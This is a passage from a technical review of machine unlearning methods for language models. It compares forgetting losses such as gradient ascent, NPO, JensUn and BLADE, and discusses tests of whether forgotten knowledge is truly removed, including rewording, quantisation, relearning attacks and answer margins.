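Setting a target for the loss would not be enough on its own. Zhao and colleagues used four methods to make a model forget one class of handwritten digits. With every method, the forget loss ended between 4.37 and 4.40 and the model got every forgotten digit wrong. Yet one method's outputs were about 58 times further from the retrained model's than another's.

### Adding a retain loss

Maini and colleagues also tested gradient difference (GradDiff), which is ascent with a retain term. They gave the two terms equal weight and drew one random retain example for each forget example. This did better than ascent alone, but still not well. When they trained Llama-2-7B to forget 5 per cent of TOFU, its answers about retained authors got sharply worse along with its answers about forgotten ones. Answers about real authors suffered less, and general knowledge hardly changed. During the runs,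 utility first dropped and then recovered, while forget quality rose and then fell.

Zhao and colleagues work out exactly when the two terms balance in linear regression, and a model with a single weight $\theta$ is enough to show the idea. Suppose the retained data pull the weight towards 2 and the forget set, a quarter as strong, pulls it towards 3. Training on everything gives $\theta = 2.2$, and retraining without the forget set gives 2. Gradient difference with forget weight $\rho$ minimises

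$$2(\theta-2)^2 - \frac{\rho}{2}(\theta-3)^2.$$

| Forget weight $\rho$ | Final $\theta$ | Distance from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 3.9 | −37 | 39 |
| 4 or more | none | unlimited |

Below $\rho = 4$ the retain term curves upwards more steeply than the forget term curves downwards, so a minimum exists, but it vanishes at $\rho = 4$. No positive $\rho$ makes training converge to the retrained model, and any $\rho$ above two thirds leaves the model further from it than the original, which was only 0.2 away.

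In the general theorem, the limit on $\rho$ is lower when the forget examples are more distinctive, once the retained data are taken into account. When Zhao and colleagues set the weight by this rule on handwritten digits, it varied by a factor of ten among random forget sets, which suggests that a weight tuned on one deletion request may fail on the next. The exact threshold applies to squared error, where both terms grow at the same rate. With cross-entropy, the data affect the balance differently, but the weight still matters, as the earlier example of Anna's name in two contexts showed.

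Overlap between the forget and retain sets causes a separate problem. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give an example with four identical training points, two of which the model must forget. With equal weights, the upward push from the two forgotten points cancels the downward push from the two retained ones, so the model behaves as if all four had been removed. In their small example, this moves the decision boundary to a worse solution, and further training on the retain set does not always reverse the change.

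Developers mostly treat the weight as something to tune. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set, which amounts to a low $\rho$. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) derives a nearly exact condition under which mixing ascent and descent, with the noise of small training batches included, pushes a model away from its original minimum. Huang and colleagues tried a range of weights on TOFU and found that, at every weight, ascent on the forget set reduced utility more and moved the model further from the original than descent on the same data did. The comparison somewhat favors descent, because the model had already learned that data and descent had little left to change.

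### Stopping early

The strongest argument for gradient ascent is that it works if it stops in time. In the single-weight example with $\rho = 1$, training moves the weight from 2.2 to 1.67, passing the correct value of 2 on the way. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single ascent step can remove the influence of one training example from a small network if the step is the right size and the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another.

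Finding the right moment to stop is much harder in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that the best stopping time varied across tasks without any pattern they could discern. Forget quality could identify it on TOFU, but only because the benchmark supplies a retrained model for comparison, and a developer who had such a model would use it instead of the unlearned one.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested how often ascent succeeds on CIFAR-10, with and without descent on the retain set. For each setting, they compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. Some runs of plain ascent seemed to work when the forget set was only ten random images. But picking those runs required knowing the right learning rate and stopping step, and they warn that with enough settings and a small enough forget set, one run will look good by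 chance. On another forget set, containing 0.2 per cent of the data, ascent with descent succeeded but still used about a quarter of the compute needed for full retraining.

Sometimes no stopping point brings the model closer to the retrained one. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove this for a simplified logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, in which each feature can be studied separately. Suppose a feature appears in 100 of 900 retained examples and 5 of 100 forgotten ones, always with the same label. With a penalty strength of 0.01, their formulas give the feature a weight of 1.78 in the original model and 1.81 after retraining, because examples with the feature now make up a slightly larger share of the data. Gradient difference, with its two loss terms weighted equally, settles at 1.44. The original weight lies between 1.44 and 1.81, so gradient difference moves away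 from the retrained model from the first step. The same happens whenever the feature is no more common in the forget set than in the retain set.

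## Forgetting losses that have a floor

Developers have bounded forgetting by reducing the gradient on text the model has already forgotten, training the model to give a specific output instead, switching the loss off at a threshold, or limiting the weights. The choice also affects what the model writes when asked about the forgotten material, which gradient ascent does not specify.

### Weakening the push as forgetting proceeds

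Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a direct replacement for gradient ascent. They derived it from DPO. A forget set supplies only rejected answers, so they dropped the chosen answer from the formula, which leaves

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the whole unwanted answer under the current model, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the model made before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The ratio of two probabilities cannot be negative, so the loss cannot go below zero.

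To find the gradient, write $u$ for $\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$. The loss on one answer is then $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta u})$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is

$$w = \frac{2e^{\beta u}}{1+e^{\beta u}} = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

Gradient ascent minimises $\log p$, for which the same derivative is always 1. An NPO step is therefore a gradient ascent step in which each example's gradient has an extra factor of $w$. At the start $p$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}$, so $w$ is 1 and both methods take the same first step. After that, $w$ shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. For a one-token answer with $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.5$, it takes these values:

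| Current probability $p$ | Weight at $\beta=1$ | Weight at $\beta=0.1$ | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.60 | 1 |

As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. For small $\beta$, $(p/p_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$ is close to $1+\beta\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$, and the loss on one answer is close to

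$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log p - \log p_{\text{ref}}.$$

Only the middle term, which is the gradient ascent loss, depends on the model being trained. The floor exists for every positive $\beta$, but it lies $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2$ below the starting value. This distance is 1.4 at $\beta=1$ and 13.9 at $\beta=0.1$, and it grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

For longer answers the weight falls sooner, because NPO computes it from the probability of the whole answer. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and the probability of each one halves. The ratio $p/p_{\text{ref}}$ is then $2^{-50}$, and even at $\beta=0.1$ the weight is only 0.06, although every token is still half as likely as before. A variant called SimNPO divides the log-probability by the answer's length $|y|$ and does without the frozen copy. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric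 Two-Task Learning Problem*, give its loss as

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p-\gamma\right)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is an adjustable margin. The push now fades according to how likely the answer's tokens are on average, whatever their probability was before unlearning.

### A floor that training never reaches

Like the unlikelihood loss, NPO has a floor but no finite minimiser, so training keeps changing the model, but more and more slowly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total change grows logarithmically in their two-class logistic model, provided the learning rate is at most 1.

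The difference is large even for one token. In the thousand-step example, where gradient ascent lowered the log-probability to about −1,000, NPO lowers it to about −53 with $\beta=0.1$ and about −8 with $\beta=1$. With $\beta=1$, ten times as many steps would lower it by only another 2.3. Zhang and colleagues think some divergence is probably unavoidable when the aim is to undo training, but they object to how fast gradient ascent diverges.

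One of their experiments suggests that slower divergence is more than a form of early stopping. They trained a small classifier on 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples, searched for a good learning rate for each method, and ran each for 2,000 steps. They then plotted every run as a path, with distance from the retrained model on the forget set along one axis and on the retain set along the other. Each path includes every possible stopping point. NPO offered better trade-offs than gradient ascent, both with and without a retain term, and its path approached that of gradient ascent as they lowered $\beta$. NPO probably does better because $w$ differs between examples, so a forgotten example stops contributing to the updates while others continue to.

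The evidence on language models is less clear. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, Zhang and colleagues reported every method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which is fairer to gradient ascent than using the final models. When they removed 5 per cent of the data, only the NPO variants passed the 0.05 threshold. At 10 per cent, NPO with a retain term was the only method to pass while keeping most of its utility. But all methods used the same learning rate, and with 200 questions in batches of 32, an epoch lasts about six steps, so gradient ascent could have briefly done well between two measurements. NPO's forget quality stayed level for several epochs, so a developer would have found it much easier to stop at a good point.

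After unlearning with NPO and a retain term, the model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences that followed the pattern of the true answers but had the facts wrong. The fluency seems to come largely from the retain term. In the 10 per cent task, raising that term's weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but raising it further to 5 made forget quality worse again. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence patterns and the NPO term removes particular facts. This behaviour scores well on TOFU because a model retrained without the authors also writes full sentences with invented details. With larger retain weights, the method could forget even 50 or 90 per cent of the benchmark, passing the threshold with utility above 0.55.

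NPO did much worse in tests by Xiao and colleagues on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They measured the damage to general knowledge with MMLU, another multiple-choice test. In both, random guessing scores about 25 per cent. These are their results for the biology questions:

| Training | Hazardous biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4 | 59.8 |
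| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| NPO | 27.1 | 30.8 |
| SimNPO | 24.8 | 27.1 |
| Gradient ascent + retain term | 24.7 | 25.1 |
| NPO + retain term | 30.5 | 38.2 |
| Gradient ascent + retain term, with SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| NPO + retain term, with SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 |

The paper's own method, SAGO, leaves the losses unchanged and changes how their gradients combine. For each parameter, it uses only the retain gradient if the two gradients have opposite signs, and only the forget gradient if they agree. This raised MMLU by 29 points for gradient ascent and by 18 for NPO. With SAGO, gradient ascent, which has no floor, ended within two points of NPO, which has one, on general knowledge, and it forgot slightly more. A whole field of biology probably shares far more with the retain data than 200 invented authors do. When the model had to forget biology, conflict between the two gradients caused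 most of the damage to general knowledge, and a floor under the forget loss did little to prevent it.

### Training towards a refusal

A developer can also train the model to give a particular new answer. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, do this with a method called JensUn. For each forget question, the target is the phrase "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the original answer. At each position, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution $P$ and a distribution $Q$ that puts all its probability on the target token:

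$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

Because $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, neither can be more than twice $M$ at any token. Each KL term is therefore at most $\log 2$, and the loss lies between 0 and about 0.69. On the retain set, JensUn uses the same divergence to keep the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

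Ordinary cross-entropy training on "No idea" also has a floor at zero, and neither loss has a finite minimiser, so JensUn's advantage must come from something else. Singh and colleagues attribute it to the gradient at the start of training. Let $q$ be the probability of the target token. They prove that the absolute values of the gradient over all logits sum to $2(1-q)$ for the KL divergence from the target, which here equals cross-entropy, and to $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for the Jensen–Shannon loss.

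| Probability of the target token | Push from cross-entropy | Push from Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.998 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.275 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

Before unlearning, a model that knows an answer is very unlikely to say "No idea". If the target token starts with a probability of 0.001, the gradient from cross-entropy is about 290 times as large as the gradient from the Jensen–Shannon loss. The retain loss has no gradient at that point because the model still matches its original, so nothing opposes the first large steps. In the runs with KL divergence, the quality of the model's general answers dropped early and never recovered. With the Jensen–Shannon loss, the forget and retain gradients stayed similar in size and quality held steady.

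The benefit comes from smaller updates at the start of training. Slowly warming up the learning rate might give cross-entropy part of this benefit, but it would shrink the updates for all tokens together, whereas the Jensen–Shannon loss adjusts to each token separately.

The refusals held up well when Singh and colleagues varied the questions. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 paraphrases of a question, asked both alone and after other questions and answers. By this measure, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could answer none of the questions it was trained to forget in their collection of little-known facts. In models trained with other methods, the same test revealed knowledge that a single question had not revealed.

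### Training towards uncertainty

High entropy is another possible target. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, point out that lowering one token's probability can leave the model just as sure of another, as happened with "Maria" in the toy model. Their method, PALU, takes the $K$ tokens that the original model considered likeliest at a position and pulls all their logits towards one constant $c$:

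$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(z_i-c)^2.$$

This loss has a floor and a finite minimiser, where all $K$ logits equal $c$. In the toy model, with $K=3$, each name would have a probability of one third. In a larger vocabulary, a low $c$ also moves probability from these candidates to the other tokens.

PALU applies the loss only to the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase and uses a KL penalty to preserve the ordinary words in the answer. When Zhai and colleagues removed 5 per cent of TOFU from Llama-2-7B, PALU kept a utility of 0.624, compared with 0.628 before unlearning and 0.592 for NPO. Both methods passed the forget-quality test easily. PALU's higher utility can't all be credited to the squared loss, because PALU also changes far fewer tokens than NPO does.

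*BLADE* raises entropy over the whole vocabulary, up to its cut-off. For a position with entropy $H$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the forget loss is

$$\max(0,\ \tau\log V - H),$$

with $\tau$ set to 0.7. With 32,000 tokens, the cut-off is an entropy of 7.26, which is what an even spread over about 1,400 tokens would have. Any distribution beyond the cut-off is a minimiser, so the retain loss alone decides where the model settles among them.

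Entropy has a maximum of $\log V$, which a uniform distribution over the vocabulary reaches at finite logits. Entropy training therefore has a floor and a finite minimiser even without the clamp, so comparing runs with and without the clamp isolates the effect of stopping early at each token. On a benchmark for removing the text of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B, removing the clamp lowered the combined score for forgetting and retention from 0.823 to 0.780, a modest difference from a single random seed. The score fell much further, to 0.233, without the constraint that protects the retain loss, and to 0.459 without the low-rank adapters.

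The same experiments tested other forget losses in the otherwise unchanged method. Gradient ascent scored 0.160 because it destroyed the retained knowledge. NPO preserved that knowledge but scored 0.009 because the model could still reproduce the text it was meant to forget almost perfectly. *BLADE* concludes that only a bounded, self-limiting forget loss works with its kind of constraint. NPO is also bounded and self-limiting, so its failure must have another cause, possibly that its weight fades too soon on long passages, as in the 50-token example.

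*BLADE* reports that its models, trained to be this uncertain, sometimes answer forget questions with strings of meaningless tokens, while their answers to retain questions stay coherent.

### Limiting the weights, and smoothing the labels

Garg and colleagues limit the weights instead of the loss. An ordinary low-rank adapter adds the product of two small matrices, $AB^{\top}$, to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$. They pass that product through a bounded function $\phi$:

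$$W = W_0 + \phi(AB^{\top}).$$

If $\phi$ is the hyperbolic tangent or sine, no entry of the frozen matrix can change by more than 1, however large $A$ and $B$ become. This limit may indirectly give the loss a floor, but that floor need not be near the loss at which the model has forgotten enough.

They tested it by making Phi-1.5B forget 10 per cent of TOFU, using gradient ascent with a retain term throughout. With ordinary adapters, the size of the gradient reached 100,000 within 1,000 steps, while with the sine it stayed between 10 and 100.

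| Adapter | Forget quality | Utility | Word overlap with the forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $10^{-15}$ | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Tanh | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Sine | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The tanh row is cleaner evidence for the effect of the bound itself, because a high-frequency sine also lets the adapter express more complex changes. Forget quality rose with the sine's frequency up to about 100. Both the tanh and sine versions reduced word overlap to well below the retrained model's. The loss still rewards moving away from the old answer and has no term for what should replace it.

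*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* uses smoothed labels to add a replacement for the forgotten text. The method groups each forget text with several "normal" texts, either similar passages from the retain set or a safe reply such as "I don't know". A smoothing rate sets the weight of each text. At a rate of zero, the method is plain gradient ascent. At a rate of −4, with three normal texts per forget text, the forget text gets an ascent weight of 4 and each normal text gets an ordinary training weight of 1. The ascent term is then stronger than in plain gradient ascent and still has no floor.

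Label smoothing had uneven results on the smallest TOFU task. On OPT-2.7B, the best smoothing rates raised forget quality from 0.05 under gradient ascent to 0.40, with slightly lower utility. On Phi-1.5B, forget quality rose only from 0.05 to 0.10, and on Llama-2-7B no rate beat plain gradient ascent. Smoothed labels work more like a well-chosen retain term than like a bound.

### Which new behaviour is wanted

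NPO with a retain term tends to produce a fluent wrong answer, JensUn tends to produce a refusal, and *BLADE* sometimes produces gibberish. TOFU's forget quality is higher for fluent wrong answers because they resemble what a retrained model would write. *Unlearners Can Lie* instead requires a model to say that it does not know, and to give the same response when asked again. A model that confidently invents an answer about a withdrawn painkiller fails this standard, even if a retrained model would have made the same mistake.

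The paper tests nine methods on the hazardous biology questions of WMDP. In one test, it adds "I don't know" to each question as option E. Models trained with NPO often chose this option, which can look like honesty, because they had learned to avoid the usual answers and had settled on a position in the list. When the researchers replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with NPO chose it 71.1 per cent of the time, compared with 71.0 per cent for "I don't know". When they shuffled the options on another model, Zephyr-7B, the rates for "I don't know" and the weather sentence fell to 19 and 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

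The researchers found similar behavior in several methods based on gradient ascent, and these models had also become extremely confident in their first token, which was often rare or irrelevant. An appendix attributes this to an unbounded loss in both gradient ascent and NPO. This is wrong for NPO, because the loss printed there approaches zero as the answer's probability falls. A better explanation for the misplaced confidence is that neither loss has a term for what the model should output instead. The results may also understate how well NPO works, because the researchers used ready-made NPO checkpoints, and the one for Zephyr-7B was badly damaged. It answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 before unlearning.

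Training on refusals had the opposite problem. The 8-billion-parameter model learned to refuse in some contexts but retained the knowledge. After it was trained to say "I don't know", its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 70.7 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent before. When the researchers first scrambled Zephyr-7B's internal representations with RMU and then trained it to refuse, it refused 63 per cent of open questions, but after one follow-up question it still refused in only 26 per cent of all cases. The researchers did not test JensUn, which also trains towards a refusal, so its good results on paraphrased questions do not establish how it would perform on these tests.

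Their own remedy, ReVa, also starts from a model scrambled with RMU. It trains the model to move its internal activations on forget text towards those it produces when facing a question it cannot answer. The loss is a squared distance, so it has a floor and an explicit target. After this training, Zephyr-7B refused 61 per cent of questions at first and 45 per cent after one follow-up. In a longer test, refusals fell from 64 per cent in the first round to 25 per cent in the fifth. Without RMU beforehand, the model refused only about 2 per cent of questions and still answered most of the multiple-choice ones correctly.

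*BLADE* defends its meaningless output on similar grounds. For private or dangerous information, a reply that plainly contains nothing may mislead people less than a plausible invention, and a developer could replace it with a standard "I don't know". But obvious ignorance can also reveal information. *BLADE* also ran a membership inference test, which estimates whether a text was in the training data. A score of zero means the forgotten text looks no different from text that was not in the training data, and a strongly negative score means it still looks familiar. After 1 per cent of TOFU was removed, NPO scored −88 and *BLADE* +88. *BLADE* counts its positive score as clean forgetting, though the benchmark nominally treats it as too much forgetting. If a patient's record looks less familiar to the model than records it was never trained on, an outsider could guess that someone had asked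 for its removal.

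## Whether bounded forgetting removes knowledge or hides it

A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the information, or it may still hold it in its weights and have learned to say something else. In either case, it may refuse, invent facts or produce gibberish. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, describe the ideal as a model whose weights carry almost no information about the forget set. Nobody can measure that directly in a large model, so researchers reword the questions or slightly disturb the weights and check whether the forgotten answers come back.

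### Rewording, rounding and relearning

The easiest way to check whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden is to reword the questions. Singh and colleagues use a strict test that counts a fact as remembered if the model answers any rewording correctly. On direct questions from RWKU, a benchmark of facts about famous people, this test raised the measured accuracy of a GradDiff model from 0 to 22 per cent and that of an NPO model from 24 to 50 per cent. Because a model given so many attempts would soon guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, their own dataset, Less Prominent Facts, asks for names, dates and places from five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials.

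Quantisation tests change the weights without any training. Quantisation stores each weight at low precision to save memory, and with 4 bits a weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.33 to 0.31, both round to 0.3, so quantisation undoes the change. *QUAIL* (2026) says that this nullifies unlearning when most weights have moved by less than half a step. That threshold is too high, because a weight that moves by 0.4 of a step still has about a 40 per cent chance of rounding to a different value. Rounding undoes nearly all the changes only when they are much smaller than a step.

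By this reasoning, a loss whose gradient fades should be more vulnerable to quantisation than gradient ascent, because it tends to move the weights less. The published results are inconclusive. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a severe loss of utility after quantisation for both gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that quantisation recovered little private information alone, but more when combined with other attacks. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a 4-bit model scored 9.4 points higher than the full-precision model on questions about forgotten news, but 5.4 points lower on questions about forgotten books.

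Relearning tests are harder to pass. The tested facts must be missing from the fine-tuning data, since any model can learn what it is shown. Xiao, Xu and colleagues give the attacker 80 per cent of the forget set and test the model on the other 20 per cent. They split the set so that the two parts share as little information as possible.

Fine-tuning also teaches the style of the expected answers, so the test needs a control model that never knew the facts and is given the same data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made such a comparison on TOFU, although its attacker had the forget set itself. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, with NPO and by training on "I don't know" all regained the forgotten content quickly, while the control, a model retrained without that content, learned it more slowly. Gradient ascent is the only one of the three methods whose loss has no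 floor, but this made no obvious difference to how quickly the content came back.

### The answer margin

Yin and colleagues looked for a measurement on the unlearned model that would predict how much it recovers. Their answer margin compares the right token with its strongest rival:

$$m = \log p(\text{right token}) - \log p(\text{likeliest other token}).$$

Both probabilities come from the same softmax, so the margin is the difference between two logits. In the toy model, "Anna" starts with a margin of 1 over "Maria", and five steps of gradient ascent reduce it to about −5. Most tokens in an answer are easy enough that every model is confident about them, so Yin and colleagues take the margin only at the position with the highest entropy, where the model is least certain. They then average these margins over the forget set.

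The target is the margin of a model trained only on the retain set. On TOFU, with 10 per cent of the data to forget, that margin was −4.01 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, −4.17 for the 3-billion model and −4.93 for the 8-billion model. At −4.01, the correct token is typically about 55 times less likely than the most likely alternative.

At each of the three sizes, Yin and colleagues measured 14 unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU, the constrained method PDU, NPO, seven variants of NPO that add a defence against relearning, SimNPO, UNDIAL and JensUn. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size, the margin stayed above the margin of the model that had never seen the data. At the smallest size the margins ran from −2.33 to −0.14, which makes the right token 1.2 to 10 times less likely than its rival. They call this pattern the margin cliff.

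The exception was the GradDiff model with 8 billion parameters, at −5.42. Yin and colleagues set it aside as collapsed. Its answers about real authors and world facts had almost no overlap with the correct ones, but its MMLU accuracy was 0.659, compared with 0.670 before unlearning. The model had lost more of its ability to write answers than of its general knowledge.

These are the results of their 20-example relearning test for six of the methods on the 1-billion-parameter model. The overlap score is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

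| Method | Floor under the forget loss | Push fades as the right token becomes rare | Answer margin | Utility before relearning | Overlap after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | No | No | −2.33 | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| RMU | Yes | No | −1.22 | 0.571 | 0.471 |
| NPO | Yes | Yes | −2.03 | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| SimNPO | Yes | Yes | −0.59 | 0.594 | 0.458 |
| UNDIAL | Yes | No | −0.14 | 0.574 | 0.381 |
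| JensUn | Yes | Yes | −0.56 | 0.582 | 0.447 |

NPO recovered the least of these six methods, but it had also lost the most utility, so the comparison does not control for retained ability. Neither a lower bound on the loss nor a gradient that shrinks as forgetting proceeds distinguishes the methods that recovered much from those that recovered little.

Overlap scores can also be high for false answers and low for true ones. Singh and colleagues show that "The capital of France is Marseille" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.83 against the true sentence, while "Of France, Paris is the capital" gets 0.17. TOFU's answers follow set patterns, and the retrained models of Huang and colleagues and of Garg and colleagues had overlaps of 0.41 and 0.43. Yin and colleagues report an average of 0.41 after relearning, which is no higher, though their models were different. Part of what came back may therefore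 be the pattern of the sentences. Some of it was certainly knowledge, because in one example from Yin and colleagues the relearned GradDiff model gives a forgotten author's full name exactly.

### Whether fading gradients explain the cliff

Yin and colleagues attribute the cliff to the way forgetting losses fade. The retain set contains about 44 per cent of the two-word sequences in the forget questions and answers, so the retain loss counteracts the forgetting loss on shared tokens. If the push to forget fades, the margin settles too high, as the probability did in the two-context example of Anna's name.

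Their theorem is short. If the right token has probability $p$, no rival can have more than $1-p$, so

$$m \ge \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the average of the right-hand side exceeds the retrained model's margin, the unlearned model's margin must exceed it too. The measured averages met this condition in 34 of the 42 cases. The algebra is correct, but it can't explain why the unlearned models' margins have the values they do, because it only gives a lower bound on margins that Yin and colleagues had already measured.

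The explanation assumes that the retain loss keeps $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ above some level at the end of training. For the ten methods whose push fades with the token's probability, the argument about push and pull makes this plausible. For GradDiff, RMU, PDU and UNDIAL, the push does not fade in that way, and Yin and colleagues say they assume the condition without deriving it. Yet those four ended above the retrained model in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 30 of 30 for the other ten. If fading were the main reason for the cliff, the gap between the two groups should be much wider. GradDiff or RMU did have the lowest margin at every size, which gives their view some support.

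Other evidence suggests that fading weights do limit NPO's forgetting. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) tracked NPO's weight on each example while Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5 per cent of TOFU. The average weight fell to nearly zero shortly after the first epoch, and the amount of extractable text hardly changed from then on. Under gradient ascent, the amount of extractable text quickly fell to zero while the loss kept falling.

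Many of the 14 models may not have been trained for long enough. CRNPO, one of the defended variants of NPO, scored highest in the relearning test, with an overlap of 0.579. But its forgetting scores before the test imply an overlap of at least 0.77. (The two figures come from different evaluation programs, which agree closely on forgetting.) Fine-tuning on 20 examples seems to have lowered its overlap with the answers it was meant to forget. If so, its high score after relearning shows that the model never forgot them, and the theorem, which describes a model at a minimum of its loss, may not apply to it.

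The cliff also largely disappears on MUSE's news articles, where 11 of 13 methods ended within 1.1 of the retrained model's margin. Their average overlap rose only from 0.047 to 0.053 after relearning.

The margin predicts recovery after relearning fairly well. Yin and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.91, at the smallest size, between the margin's distance from the retrained model and the overlap after relearning. That figure pools the 14 original models with 14 that they had trained further with their own remedy, and the two groups differ greatly on both measures. Among the 14 original models alone, the correlation is about 0.60, calculated from their published numbers. The models that fit worst are GradDiff, which had the lowest margin but recovered more than most, and UNDIAL, which had the highest margin but recovered less than most.

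### A hinge on the margin

The remedy, Margin Calibration, adds a loss that depends on the margin directly. For each token of a forgotten answer it is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1+e^{\kappa(m-m_{\text{ref}})}\right),$$

where $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the retrained model's margin for the same token and $\kappa$ is 5. This function is a smoothed hinge, nearly a straight line above the target and nearly flat below it. It has a floor at zero and, like NPO, no finite minimiser. What differs is where the push fades. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.01, its rival 0.1, and the target margin is −4. The unlikelihood loss pushes the token's logit down with a force of 0.01, but the hinge still pushes with a force of nearly 1. One unit below the target, the hinge's push is down to 0.007.

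The hinge raises the logit of the highest-scoring wrong token by exactly as much as it lowers the logit of the right one. Training therefore promotes whichever wrong answer the model already ranks highest, a weakness the hinge shares with gradient ascent. In some of Yin and colleagues' examples, the treated models confidently give wrong names. To limit other damage, Yin and colleagues add a KL penalty on general instructions and keep the original method's loss throughout training.

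Across the 14 methods at the smallest size, the average overlap after relearning on 20 examples fell from 0.41 to 0.18, and every method improved. With 100 examples, no treated model exceeded 0.33. Average utility, measured with the same program for both sets of models, fell from 0.27 to 0.11. Multiple-choice knowledge declined less, especially in the larger models. At 8 billion parameters, 11 of the 14 models stayed within 0.03 of their earlier MMLU accuracy. The treated JensUn model of that size fell to 0.235, slightly below the accuracy expected from guessing.

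The margins also fell much too far, ending on average 30.8 below the retrained model's. That gap makes the right token roughly $10^{13}$ times less likely, relative to its rival, than in a model that had never seen it. The hinge has almost no gradient at that depth, so the original losses or the parameters that tokens share probably drove the margins lower. An overlap of 0.18 is also well below what retrained models usually score on TOFU.

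Such extreme suppression is easy to detect. A membership inference test based on the model's loss scored an average of 0.85 before the treatment and 0.17 after it, where 0.5 is chance. An attacker can turn 0.17 into 0.83 by reversing every guess. The average distance from chance across five such tests barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.32.

It is also doubtful how much of the improvement comes from the hinge. Developers normally have no retrained model to supply $m_{\text{ref}}$, so Yin and colleagues also tested the original model's margins as the reference. An unlearned model mostly starts below those margins, so the hinge is largely inactive. A second hinge protects the retain set, and the method's own forget loss causes most of the forgetting. The average overlap after relearning still fell to 0.20. JensUn's fell from 0.447 to 0.026, lower than with the active hinge. Average utility across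 methods was only 0.07, so JensUn's utility may have suffered too, but its low overlap is hard to reconcile with their claim that longer training can't get a fading loss past the cliff.

For GradDiff, they ran the opposite check by removing its unbounded forget term. The hinge alone reduced the overlap from 0.429 to 0.296, and the hinge and the unbounded term together reduced it to 0.158, so much of the gain came from the unbounded term. Plain gradient ascent reduced the overlap further, to 0.040, but had a utility of zero.

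### JensUn's results in its own tests

Singh and colleagues report almost no recovery of facts unlearned with JensUn. They unlearned 100 of their historical facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then fine-tuned it for 600 steps on either unrelated general knowledge or the retain set, which covers neighbouring topics. The table gives the percentage of the 100 facts that the model could produce under the strict rewording test. The figure was 76% before unlearning.

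| Method and length of unlearning | Before relearning | After unrelated facts | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 400 steps | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL divergence towards a refusal, 400 steps | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU, 400 steps | 11 | 14 | 23 |
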